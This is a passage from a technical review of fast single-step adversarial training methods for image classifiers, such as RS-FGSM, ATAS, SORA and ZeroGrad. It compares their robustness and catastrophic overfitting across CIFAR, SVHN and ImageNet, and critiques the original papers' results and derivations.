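RS-FGSM did not collapse in 30-epoch runs at the same budget, so these runs show the search's effect on robustness separately from its effect on collapse. RS-FGSM reached 84.3% clean and 45.5% robust accuracy. The search reached 88.8% and 39.1% with two points, and 89.1% and 37.8% with three. Compared with RS-FGSM, the two-point search lost about six points of robust accuracy and gained about four and a half points of clean accuracy. Kim and colleagues note that the average training perturbation never reached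 the full budget on this schedule. Doubling the number of epochs added less than two points of robust accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether shorter perturbations alone explain the stability on the long schedule. Early in training the network misclassifies almost every image, so the search picks very short perturbations, and their average length grows as the network improves. When they used each epoch's average as the budget for an ordinary RS-FGSM run, the run collapsed. Matching the average length is therefore not enough when every image gets the same budget.

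### Replications at other budgets and on other datasets

De Jorge and colleagues used the search to train PreActResNet18 on the same short schedules as N-FGSM. The original paper recommends no settings for other budgets, so they tuned the method for every dataset and budget and kept the settings with the highest robust accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-50-10.

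| Budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 91.10% / 60.51% | 70.16% / 30.63% | 95.25% / 66.32% |
| 6/255 | 89.34% / 48.95% | 67.98% / 22.00% | 94.83% / 48.27% |
| 8/255 | 89.02% / 33.01% | 68.07% / 12.75% | 94.88% / 31.80% |
| 10/255 | 88.27% / 24.43% | 68.37% / 6.98% | 96.61% / 0.18% |
| 12/255 | 88.35% / 13.11% | 74.09% / 0.00% | 96.61% / 0.00% |
| 16/255 | 90.45% / 1.88% | 74.01% / 0.00% | not tested |

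On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the search does not prevent the collapse, but it happens only at larger perturbations. RS-FGSM works up to 6/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on SVHN, and the search raises these limits to 10/255 and 8/255. Beyond them, robust accuracy falls to almost zero and clean accuracy rises sharply. The CIFAR-100 network trained at 12/255 has higher clean accuracy than the one trained at 2/255 (72.92%).

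On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy declines steadily as the budget grows, rather than dropping suddenly. It reaches 1.88% at 16/255, where the network is hardly more useful than a collapsed one. The likely reason is that the training images became easier for the network. Training against a larger budget normally lowers clean accuracy, as it does for N-FGSM, but with the search it rises from 88.27% at 10/255 to 90.45% at 16/255. The rule for early errors may contribute to this. A larger budget makes the random start noisier, and whenever the network misclassifies the noisy start, the program trains on the clean image instead and leaves the error uncorrected.

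In Huang and colleagues' results at 8/255, the search's performance varied with the dataset and network. On CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 kept 38.82% accuracy under AutoAttack with the search, although RS-FGSM collapsed on the same network. On CIFAR-100, the search left ResNet-18 with 9.79% under PGD-10, 4.80% under PGD-50 and 1.09% under AutoAttack, and WideResNet-28-10 with 0%. RS-FGSM did not collapse on ResNet-18 and kept 19.73% under AutoAttack, so the search did worse there than the method it was supposed to stabilise. De Jorge and colleagues found the opposite at this budget on CIFAR-100, with 0.01% for RS-FGSM and 12.75% for the search. Jia and colleagues describe the search as a method that prevents collapse, but that is too general.

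The two replications also gave different results on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-18, Huang and colleagues measured 88.83% clean accuracy and 38.99% under PGD-50, close to the original 30-epoch results. De Jorge and colleagues found almost the same clean accuracy but only 33.01% robust accuracy, about six points lower, despite their tuning. Their result may therefore understate the robust accuracy the search can reach at 8/255.

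Results also conflict on whether training at a larger budget than the test budget helps. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* reports that it improves the search, though the search remains less robust than the paper's proposed regularizer. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 12/255 lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 from 33.01% to 27.36%, and training at 16/255 lowered it to 9.28%.

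### A random length instead of a search

If the search works by locating errors, more test points should help. Kim and colleagues tried two to nine points and found higher clean accuracy but no clear change in robust accuracy. De Jorge and colleagues could not prevent collapse at large budgets even with twice as many points as the original paper had tested. They then tried a control that tests no points at all. RandAlpha multiplies the RS-FGSM perturbation by a random factor t, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

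δ = t · δ_RS-FGSM

(The formula in their appendix draws a separate factor for every pixel, while a caption describes a single factor for the whole image. Only the single factor keeps the training image on the line that the search tests.)

RandAlpha needs the same amount of compute as RS-FGSM. With PreActResNet18, it avoided collapse at every budget and was more robust than the search on all three datasets, so de Jorge and colleagues dropped the search from their experiments with WideResNet-28-10. The table gives RandAlpha's results on that larger network. RS-FGSM had no robust accuracy there at any of these budgets. The table also includes N-FGSM for comparison, with adjusted settings where its defaults fail.

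| Dataset and budget | RandAlpha, clean | RandAlpha, robust | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 89.16% | 39.37% | 81.59% | 49.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 83.23% | 8.47% | 56.73% | 25.01% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.42% | 20.27% | 56.23% | 26.77% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 58.90% | 3.63% | 38.34% | 14.27% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 93.72% | 35.73% | 88.89% | 40.50% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 93.96% | 11.10% | 87.52% | 22.43% |

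Like the search, RandAlpha has high clean accuracy but weak robustness, as expected from its short perturbations. The average of t² is 1/3, so a typical perturbation is about 58% as long as RS-FGSM's. At 16/255, it is about as long as an RS-FGSM perturbation at 9.2/255.

Short perturbations cannot be the whole explanation, however. On CIFAR-10, RS-FGSM already collapses with WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, where its perturbations are shorter than RandAlpha's at 16/255. Varying the length also seems to help, perhaps because the network regularly trains on points inside the box and is less likely to become vulnerable there. This would fit the failure of Kim and colleagues' scheduled run, which used the search's average length but the same budget for every image.

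Knowing where the network fails therefore seems to add little. A random step length gives more stable training without extra forward passes, although the comparison is less certain on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Huang and colleagues' results for the search are about as good as RandAlpha's. The two methods also differ in average step length, so a stricter test would shuffle the lengths chosen by the search among the images in each batch. This would keep the distribution of lengths and remove only the information about each image.

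## Setting the step size separately for each image

Kim and colleagues' search adjusts each perturbation after the attack by testing the network at several points along the step. Huang and colleagues' method, adversarial training with adaptive step size (ATAS), sets each image's step size before the attack, based on the size of that image's gradients in earlier epochs, which takes no extra forward passes.

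Longer steps make networks more robust, but steps that are too long cause catastrophic overfitting, so using one step size for all images is a compromise. Wong and colleagues saw this overfitting with steps above 11/255 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Some images cause problems at shorter steps than others, so ATAS gives images different step sizes.

### Images with large gradients distort first

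Huang and colleagues first trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using RS-FGSM with settings that do not cause catastrophic overfitting, namely a budget of 8/255, a step of 10/255 and 30 epochs. In every epoch they recorded the length of each image's gradient at its random starting point. They then ranked the training images by average gradient length and split them into ten equal subsets. Each class made up between 8.98% and 10.86% of every subset, so the ranking does not simply separate easy classes from hard ones.

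Next they trained a new network with a step of 14/255, which is long enough to cause collapse, and plotted the average loss around the tenth of images with the largest gradients and the tenth with the smallest. The loss surface became distorted first around the large-gradient images, where the loss peaked before the perturbation reached its maximum allowed size. At the same point in training, the surface around the small-gradient images was less distorted.

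They also trained separate networks on only the 20%, 30% or 40% of images with the smallest or largest gradients, using the same number of weight updates for each. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, none of these networks collapsed. As the step grew, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first. The pattern was the same for ATTA, which starts each step from the image's previous perturbation. At a budget of 12/255 and steps of 15/255 or 18/255, its robust accuracy fell to nearly zero on the large-gradient subsets but not on the small-gradient ones.

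The subset experiment is stronger evidence than the loss plots because it tests the effect of changing the training data. However, it does not show that gradient size itself is the cause. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks as the network assigns a higher probability to the correct label, so images with large gradients also tend to be harder for the network to classify.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, sorted images by that confidence and reached a similar conclusion. They divided each batch of 128 images into four groups and raised the budget of one group from 8/255 to 16/255. Training remained stable when that group had high confidence but was more likely to collapse when it had low confidence. With 32 groups of four images, raising the budget to 12/255 for one low-confidence group, about 3% of the batch,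 could still cause a collapse. Lowering the budget to 4/255 for the four lowest-confidence images raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47.

### From gradient size to step size

ATAS keeps one number v for each image, a running average of its squared gradient length, and updates it once per epoch:

v ← β · v + (1 − β) · ‖∇ₓ L‖²

α = γ / (c + √v)

The attack already computes this gradient, so the extra work is negligible. Huang and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ/c to 16/255, which is the longest possible step. The constant c is the gradient length at which the step falls to half its maximum. It is 0.01 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.1 for ImageNet, where larger images have longer gradients. With c = 0.01, the steps are:

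| √v | Step size α |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16/255 |
| 0.01 | 8/255 |
| 0.03 | 4/255 |
| 0.07 | 2/255 |

At a budget of 8/255, a step of more than 16/255 has the same effect as a step of 16/255, because projection keeps each pixel's perturbation between −8/255 and +8/255. The average v starts at zero, so the first steps are slightly too long. An image with a constant gradient length of 0.03 gets a step of 5.1/255 in the first epoch and 4.4/255 in the second, before settling near 4/255.

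The method relies on an image's past gradients being a good guide to its current one. Huang and colleagues checked this by tracking the 10% of images with the smallest gradients, the middle 10% and the 10% with the largest. After the first few epochs, gradient norms and step sizes stayed fairly stable in all three groups, except for jumps when ATAS reset its stored perturbations.

One experiment added only the adaptive step to RS-FGSM and trained WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255. Training collapsed with a fixed step of 8/255 but not with adaptive steps, which averaged 10.8/255. Adaptive steps are shorter for images with large gradients and longer for images with small ones. Because their average was longer than the fixed step, they do not prevent collapse by shortening the attack overall.

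A short step from a random start cannot reach every point in the box, so the full ATAS method reuses perturbations, as ATTA does. Here too, ATAS avoided collapse with an average step of 9.3/255, while ATTA collapsed with a fixed step of 8/255.

These tests do not show that each image's step size has to match its gradient. De Jorge and colleagues also stabilised RS-FGSM by scaling its perturbations at random, though the scaled perturbations were shorter on average. Nobody seems to have trained with ATAS's step sizes assigned to the wrong images, which would show how much the matching matters.

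### How much robustness ATAS adds

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in Huang and colleagues' experiments. ATTA is the same method as ATAS with a fixed step.

| Dataset and network | Budget | RS-FGSM | ATTA | ATAS | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 42.95% | 42.51% | 45.38% | 45.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 0.00% | 17.02% | 21.09% | 23.34% |
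| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 0.00% | 46.84% | 48.72% | 51.27% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 16/255 | 0.00% | 19.11% | 22.58% | 27.24% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 19.73% | 21.03% | 22.62% | 23.04% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 43.58% | 45.00% | 46.01% | not run |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 0.00% | 29.46% | 30.07% | not run |

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ATAS comes within 0.6 points of PGD-10 training, which takes about four times as long (1.23 hours versus 0.30). With WideResNet-28-10, the gap is 2.6 points and PGD-10 training takes about five times as long. On ImageNet, ATAS leads ATTA by only 0.6 to 1.0 points with ResNet-50.

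ATTA does not collapse in any row of the table, so the adaptive step was not needed to prevent collapse in these settings. The adaptive step made the networks more robust, but part of that gain may come from longer steps. ATTA used a step of 4/255, less than half of ATAS's average in the earlier test, and ATTA's robust accuracy increases with step size until training collapses. A fixed step between 4/255 and 8/255 would have been a fairer comparison.

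ATAS does not need careful tuning at 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 45.20% and 45.60% as γ/c varied from 12/255 to 20/255, and between 45.01% and 45.52% as c varied from 0.005 to 0.04.

### The convergence theorem

Huang and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the regret of two simplified algorithms, one with adaptive steps and one with fixed steps. Regret is the total, over all T training steps, of how far the weights and perturbations are from the best possible ones. Both bounds grow in proportion to √T, so the average gap per step shrinks toward zero as T grows.

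The bounds differ mainly in one term. Let Gᵢ be the largest gradient length that image i can have. The term is proportional to the root mean square of the Gᵢ with fixed steps, and to their mean divided by (1 − β)^(1/4) with adaptive steps. The mean is never larger than the root mean square, and it is much smaller when a few images have very large gradients. Huang and colleagues conclude that adaptive steps always converge faster.

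That conclusion depends on an algebra slip. Dividing the fixed-step term by the adaptive one gives

(1 − β)^(1/4) · (root mean square of Gᵢ) / (mean of Gᵢ)

but the published ratio has the factor (1 − β)^(1/4) in the denominator. At β = 0.5 the factor is 0.84, so the adaptive bound is smaller only if the root mean square exceeds the mean by more than 19%. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the paper gives ratios of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 at budgets of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Corrected, they become 0.99, 1.06 and 1.13, which leaves no advantage at 8/255 and a small one at the larger budgets.

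The theorem also assumes that the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the pixels, which is not true of neural networks. Its proof needs a version of v that never decreases, but the average in ATAS can fall. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this difference in v and point out that Adam, a popular optimizer, works well in practice without the same guarantee.

The third and more important difference is that the simplified algorithms move pixels in proportion to the gradient, while ATTA and ATAS use only its sign. With proportional steps, a fixed step size moves images with large gradients further, and dividing by the gradient length evens out the distances. Sign steps with a fixed step size already move every image equally far before projection, so dividing by the gradient length makes the distances unequal. The theorem therefore does not compare ATTA with ATAS. It also does not address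 catastrophic overfitting.

In the experiments, ATAS did end with a lower training loss under PGD-10 than ATTA, by 0.05 at 8/255 and 0.12 at 16/255. ATTA's short step could also explain these gaps, since a step of 4/255 covers a smaller share of a larger budget.

### Matching the step to the noise

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*, set the step from the random noise instead of past gradients. Their concern was that noise and gradient step partly cancel in RS-FGSM. Against a network trained with TRADES at 8/255, plain FGSM succeeded on 48.48% of images, but RS-FGSM with a step of 10/255 succeeded on only 45.10%. Their method, ATSS, is supposed to lengthen the step when the noise opposes the gradient and shorten it when they agree:

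1. Draw a value η between −1 and 1 for each pixel, and add ε · η to the image.
2. Compute the sign of the gradient at the noisy image, v.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance between η and v, and the cosine of the angle between them.
4. Standardise both measures across images, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Reverse the sign of the distance and add the two to get the similarity s.
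5. Take a step of α = (1 − β · s) · α₀ from the noisy image, without projection.

The defaults are β = 0.04 and α₀ = 10/255, so an image with s = 2 gets a step of 9.2/255 and one with s = −2 gets 10.8/255. Because s is the sum of two standardised scores, its standard deviation is at most 2, and that of the step size is at most 0.8/255.

While the loss is nearly linear, the cosine similarity is mostly due to chance, and the noise opposes the gradient's sign at about half the pixels of every image. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, the cosine similarity has a standard deviation of 0.018. Standardising magnifies these small differences into step-size differences of several percent. In effect, ATSS is N-FGSM with noise of width ε and a step size that varies slightly at random around 1.25ε.

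The step size at which ATSS fails supports this interpretation. Like N-FGSM with noise of width ε, ATSS works with a step of 1.25ε but not with 1.5ε. Its accuracy under PGD-10 is 48.53% with α₀ = 10/255 and 0.01% with α₀ = 12/255. Too much variation in the step size is also harmful, and raising β to 0.20 reduces accuracy to 0.70%.

Zhao, Ding and colleagues report 46.56% with β = 0, so the small variation in step size appears to add two points. They give no standard deviations, and confirming such a large effect from such a small change would take more seeds. In their ablation, the cosine alone gives 47.39%, the distance alone 47.51%, and both together 48.53%. This is weak evidence that the two scores complement each other, because if the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, their correlation is about 0.97 and adding them does almost the same thing as doubling β. Using both scores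 with β = 0.02 gave 47.77%, close to either score alone.

After 60 epochs with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ATSS reached 44.65% accuracy under AutoAttack and 81.78% clean accuracy, compared with 43.33% and 80.27% for N-FGSM. Both methods trained in about 20 minutes, while PGD-10 training took 103 minutes and reached 45.61% under AutoAttack. With VGG-19, ATSS beat N-FGSM by half a point under AutoAttack. Under the PGD-10 attack, it beat N-FGSM by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 points on Tiny ImageNet.

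The N-FGSM baseline is credible, since other groups also measured about 44% at a budget of 8/255. Two other baselines look weak. FGSM-MEP scored 42.95%, six points below Jia and colleagues' result for the full method and one point below their result without the regularizer. ATAS scored 40.98%, well below the 45.38% originally reported. All the tests use the 8/255 budget, and ATSS may well collapse at larger budgets, where N-FGSM needs noise wider than ε.

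### ATAS against N-FGSM

Huang and colleagues did not test N-FGSM, which had appeared a few months before ATAS. Two later studies ran both methods, and N-FGSM was more robust under AutoAttack in every comparison. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Study | Dataset and network | ATAS | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SORA* | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.23% / 38.06% | 78.91% / 43.96% |
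| *SORA* | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 89.07% / 39.52% | 82.54% / 45.26% |
| *SORA* | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 63.39% / 17.50% | 53.26% / 21.81% |
| *SORA* | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 68.18% / 7.21% | 57.28% / 23.74% |
| Zhao, Ding and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.81% / 40.98% | 80.27% / 43.33% |
| Zhao, Ding and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 80.75% / 37.52% | 77.21% / 40.67% |

Neither study reproduced the original ATAS result. In the first row, clean accuracy is six points higher than Huang and colleagues reported and robust accuracy is seven points lower, which suggests that the training attack was too weak. PGD-10 training gave similar results in both papers (46.46% and 45.97%), so the general set-up probably isn't the cause. One possible cause is the handling of random crops and flips. Zheng and colleagues also saw high clean and low robust accuracy in ATTA when stored perturbations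 did not move with their images.

The settings also differ at larger budgets. Huang and colleagues kept the maximum step at 16/255, but *SORA* sets it to twice the budget, or 24/255 at a budget of 12/255. With that setting, ATAS averaged 12.08% accuracy under PGD-10, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points, compared with 38.10% in the original experiments. N-FGSM had 37.54%. The longer steps may have caused the instability.

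The evidence favours N-FGSM for now. Different research groups report similar results for it, and it stores nothing between epochs, whereas ATAS stores a perturbation for every image. The SORA group could not run ATAS on Tiny ImageNet with a single consumer graphics card because it needed too much memory.

### One step size from measured curvature

SORA, the method that gives its paper its name, adapts the step to the network's current state but uses the same setting for a whole batch. The idea is to estimate where the loss peaks along the attack direction. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, p its sign and g′ the gradient at the attacked image. If the loss is quadratic along the step, it peaks at

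α* = α / (1 − pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁)

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The fraction pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁ equals 1 if the loss is linear, and falls as the loss flattens out or turns down. Computing g′ is almost free, because the backward pass for the weight update only has to continue one layer further, to the pixels.

In practice, SORA replaces the numerator with a constant, 0.02 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 5/255. It uses a running average of the fraction over earlier batches and caps α* at twice the budget. With a budget of 8/255, α* is 5.1/255 when the fraction is 0, 10.2/255 when it is 0.5, and the maximum of 16/255 when it is above about 0.68. SORA then draws each pixel's step length at random between 0 and α* and adds the step to noise of width ε, without projecting the result to the budget.

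On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, α* stayed at its maximum except in a few early batches, so SORA was effectively a fixed scheme with random step lengths. Its accuracy under AutoAttack on ResNet-18 was 43.97%, compared with 43.96% for N-FGSM. The adaptive step mattered on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, where α* changed throughout training. With PreActResNet18, SORA reached 35.54% under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM, 0.94% for ATAS and 50.70% for PGD-10 training. Removing the adaptive step cut SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, while giving every pixel the same step length hardly changed it (45.35%).

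N-FGSM's default settings account for much of its failure on PathMNIST. In the SORA experiments, halving N-FGSM's step size to 0.5ε raised its accuracy under PGD-10 from 18.84% to 37.08% on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.73% to 39.84% on CIFAR-10. SORA's main advantage is that one set of constants worked on both datasets. With WideResNet-28 on Tiny ImageNet, however, N-FGSM had higher accuracy under AutoAttack, at 16.58% compared with 14.31% for SORA.

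### Changing the budget or the norm

After their experiments with confidence groups, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues built a method that varies each image's budget between 4/255 and 12/255. They call it DDG, for distribution-aware dynamic guidance. It ranks the images in a batch by confidence and computes

budget = 8/255 + (2/255) · [ tanh(r − 8) − tanh(120 − r) ]

where r is the rank in a batch of 128. The two tanh terms cancel for most ranks, so only about eight images at each end of the ranking get a budget far from 8/255. The formula works as intended only if rank 1 is the least confident image. The paper describes the opposite order, which would give the most vulnerable images the largest budgets.

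DDG also changes the labels of misclassified images and adds a consistency regularizer. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 59.33% under PGD-50, four points more than TDAT, the method it builds on. Under AutoAttack, DDG reached 48.08% and TDAT 48.06%, so the gain did not carry over to the stronger attack. Removing the variable budget lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by 0.9 points and clean accuracy by 1.0, so the variable budget contributes little to DDG's accuracy. The experiments with confidence groups are more useful than DDG itself for understanding collapse.

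*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) varies the norm that limits the attack instead of the attack's length. FGSM's usual norm moves every pixel equally, but other norms move pixels with larger gradients further. The method uses gradient measurements to choose the norm, and training takes 1.02 times as long as with FGSM. With a noisy start and a consistency term added, it reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. A similar term raised RS-FGSM's best result by almost ten points in Jia and colleagues' experiments, so the adaptive norm may account for only part of the 49.62%.

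## Setting small or unstable gradient entries to zero

FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.0001 gets the same full step as one with a gradient of 0.9. The sign function also jumps at zero, so if a small change in the weights turns an entry of +0.0001 into −0.0001, the pixel's perturbation switches from +8/255 to −8/255 for a step size of 8/255.

*ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi et al., 2021) presents two methods that leave some pixels out of the gradient step to prevent catastrophic overfitting. The ZeroGrad method skips the pixels with the smallest gradients, and MultiGrad skips those whose gradient changes sign between random starts.

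### The two rules

For each image, ZeroGrad goes through four steps:

1. Start from RS-FGSM's random noise and compute the gradient there.
2. Find the q-quantile of the gradient's absolute values. If q is 0.35, 35% of the entries lie below it.
3. Set those entries to zero.
4. Take a step of α in the direction of the remaining signs, and project the result to at most ε.

The usual step size is 2ε, large enough to move a pixel from one limit to the other. Every pixel that moves therefore ends at +ε or −ε, while skipped pixels keep their random starting values. Without step 3, the method at a budget of 8/255 would be RS-FGSM with a step size of 16/255, a setting in which training collapsed in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

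MultiGrad computes the gradient at several random starts, usually three, and keeps only the pixels where the gradient has the same sign at every start. It then takes a step of ε from the clean image, so each pixel's perturbation is +ε, −ε or 0.

The table shows a worked example for six pixels with ε = 8 and q = 0.35. The gradients are taken at the first random start, in units of loss per brightness level.

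| Pixel | Random start | Gradient | RS-FGSM, step 16 | ZeroGrad | Signs at three starts | MultiGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +0.90 | +8 | +8 | + + + | +8 |
| 2 | −5 | −0.02 | −8 | −5 | − + − | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | +0.40 | +8 | +8 | + + + | +8 |
| 4 | +6 | −0.60 | −8 | −8 | − − − | −8 |
| 5 | +1 | +0.05 | +8 | +1 | + + + | +8 |
| 6 | −4 | −0.30 | −8 | −8 | − − + | 0 |

ZeroGrad skips pixels 2 and 5, which have the smallest gradients. If the loss were linear, the full step would raise it by 18.16 and ZeroGrad's step would raise it by 17.75, about 2% less. MultiGrad keeps pixel 5, whose gradient is small but has a consistent sign, and skips pixel 6, whose larger gradient changes sign at the third start. Golgooni and colleagues designed MultiGrad this way because they saw no reason to think that every small entry is unstable.

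The text and pseudocode disagree for both methods. ZeroGrad's pseudocode omits the absolute value when it compares entries with the threshold, so it would zero every negative entry and move only pixels 1 and 3 in the example. The text gives the correct rule. For MultiGrad, the text keeps the first start's RS-FGSM perturbation wherever the gradient signs agree, while the pseudocode steps from the clean image. The pseudocode matches the step size that Golgooni and colleagues recommend.

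### Why small gradients might cause the collapse

Golgooni and colleagues argue that small gradient entries make training discontinuous. A weight update flips the signs of some of these entries, which abruptly changes the attack on the same image and causes a large weight update that destroys the network's robustness. The journal version of *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, 2023) describes these signs as fragile from one epoch to the next. Adversarially trained networks also tend to develop more near-zero entries in their input gradients, which would explain why robustness collapses late in training.

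Their mathematical argument starts from the fact that the FGSM perturbation δ depends on the weights θ. The full derivative of the training loss with respect to the weights therefore has two parts:

(change in loss with δ held fixed) + (change in δ) · (gradient of the loss at the attacked image)

The derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is infinite. The second part can therefore be infinite if an entry of the input gradient is exactly zero. The two parts should cancel at a minimum, but training updates the weights using only the first part. Golgooni and colleagues conclude that the network may make a huge update as it approaches a minimum.

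This does not follow, because the loss jumps where a sign flips, so it has no derivative there and a minimum need not satisfy the condition. The training program also treats the perturbation as fixed, so nothing forces the first part to grow until it cancels the second. The informal argument about flipping signs is more convincing than the derivation.

Golgooni and colleagues trained PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a step of 2ε and measured how far the weights of three convolution kernels moved in each epoch. The movement jumped in the epoch of the collapse, as did the difference between RS-FGSM perturbations of the same batch in consecutive epochs. When they zeroed the smallest 35% of gradient entries, there was no such jump and no collapse, so the experiments do not establish whether the jumps caused the collapse or the collapse caused the jumps.

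A comparison with PGD-10 is more informative. For a network trained with FGSM, it measures the share of pixels that each attack moved in the opposite direction from PGD-10.

| Attack | One epoch before collapse | One epoch after |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 17.58% | 48.53% |
| ZeroGrad, q = 0.4 | 6.49% | 28.66% |
| MultiGrad, three starts | 11.48% | 12.82% |

FGSM and ZeroGrad used the same gradient here, so the difference between them comes from the 40% of pixels that ZeroGrad skips. Before the collapse, about 28% of those small-gradient pixels differed from PGD-10, compared with 11% of the others. Small entries were much less reliable, which is consistent with the explanation. After the collapse, the figures were about 50% and 48%, so even the large entries were little better than chance.

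Golgooni and colleagues take MultiGrad's steady rate of disagreement with PGD-10 as a sign that it resembles PGD, but after the collapse, random signs would give almost the same rate. If the signs at three starts were random, they would all agree at a quarter of the pixels, and half of those, or 12.5% of all pixels, would disagree with PGD-10. The rate may therefore have stayed steady because MultiGrad skipped most of the image.

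*SORA*, which comes from the same laboratory, explains the harm from small entries by the curvature of the loss. Consider one pixel on its own, with gradient g and second derivative h. A step of α in the direction of the gradient's sign changes the loss by about

α|g| + ½α²h

This is negative if h is below −2|g|/α. With a step of 8 levels, changing pixel 2 in the example lowers the loss if its second derivative is below −0.005, while for pixel 1 the threshold is −0.225. If enough pixels lower the loss, the attacked image has a lower loss than the clean one, and Lin and colleagues linked such images to collapse. The full derivation in *SORA* is looser because it pairs each pixel's gradient with an eigenvalue of the curvature matrix, which usually involves many pixels.

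The curvature explanation agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who attribute the collapse to the loss no longer being locally linear. Small gradient entries would then be where the linear approximation fails first, rather than a separate cause. Both explanations also support some of the same remedies. Golgooni and colleagues think GradAlign works because it makes the input gradient change smoothly, which keeps the gradient's signs from flipping within the attack.

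### Capping the weight updates directly

If large weight updates cause the collapse, limiting them should prevent it. Golgooni and colleagues tried to limit them by clipping the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights. They left the pixel gradients used in the attack unchanged. They do not specify whether they clipped each entry or the gradient's overall length.

They combined the cap with RS-FGSM at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, using a step of 2ε, 30 epochs and three seeds.

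| Cap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-50), mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 46.67% | 35.11% ± 0.04 | 35.16% |
| 0.06 | 69.04% | 45.48% ± 0.17 | 45.67% |
| 0.10 | 78.23% | 31.11% ± 22.00 | 48.51% |

With a cap of 0.10, the mean, deviation and best run imply that two runs succeeded and one ended with robust accuracy near zero. The best run was slightly more robust than ZeroGrad, but this cap did not produce that result reliably. A cap of 0.06 was stable, but its clean accuracy was about 12 points lower than ZeroGrad's.

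These results fit the idea that large updates contribute to the collapse, but a simpler possible explanation is that a tight cap slows all learning, so the network never reaches the stage at which it would collapse. The low clean accuracy at caps of 0.02 and 0.06 shows that these caps did slow learning. Clipping adds almost no training time. Golgooni and colleagues suggest that a more complex clipping rule might work better.

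### Results at the standard budget

The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 for PreActResNet18 at 8/255, averaged over two seeds. ZeroGrad used q = 0.35 on CIFAR-10, 0.45 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on SVHN. The SVHN figures are for the checkpoint with the best validation score. The times are for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
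| RS-FGSM, best step listed | 45.10% | 23.78% | 38.73% | 22.5 |
| ZeroGrad | 47.55% | 25.08% | 39.42% | 22.6 |
| MultiGrad | 47.85% | 25.31% | 43.66% | 43.9 |
| GradAlign | 47.58% | 24.52% | 42.08% | 87.9 |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 26.72% | 47.28% | 33.8 |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 26.79% | 52.08% | 124.2 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, ZeroGrad matches GradAlign in about a quarter of the time. MultiGrad is harder to justify, because PGD-2 training is faster and more robust on all three datasets. MultiGrad's only speed advantage over PGD is that several GPUs can compute its gradients in parallel.

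ZeroGrad does worst on SVHN, where its accuracy falls from 39.42% under PGD to 30.07% under AutoAttack. MultiGrad's accuracy on SVHN is 38.20% under AutoAttack. The two methods are closer on CIFAR-10, where ZeroGrad reaches 43.48% under AutoAttack and MultiGrad reaches 44.39%.

Skipping pixels also shortens the perturbation, so Golgooni and colleagues tested whether RS-FGSM with a shorter step would work as well. On CIFAR-10, ZeroGrad changed each pixel by 6.5 levels on average. RS-FGSM changed it by 6.0 levels with a step of ε and 6.8 with a step of 1.25ε, and its robust accuracy was about two points lower with either step. Average perturbation size therefore does not explain ZeroGrad's higher accuracy. It may still explain some of ZeroGrad's stability on CIFAR-100, where RS-FGSM collapsed with the longer step but not with the shorter one. A stricter control would skip the same share of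 pixels at random.

### Independent tests at larger budgets

De Jorge and colleagues tested both methods with PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using three seeds. They tuned ZeroGrad's quantile for each budget and dataset to maximize robust accuracy.

| Budget | ZeroGrad, clean | ZeroGrad, robust | MultiGrad, clean | MultiGrad, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 82.62% | 47.08% | 82.33% | 47.29% |
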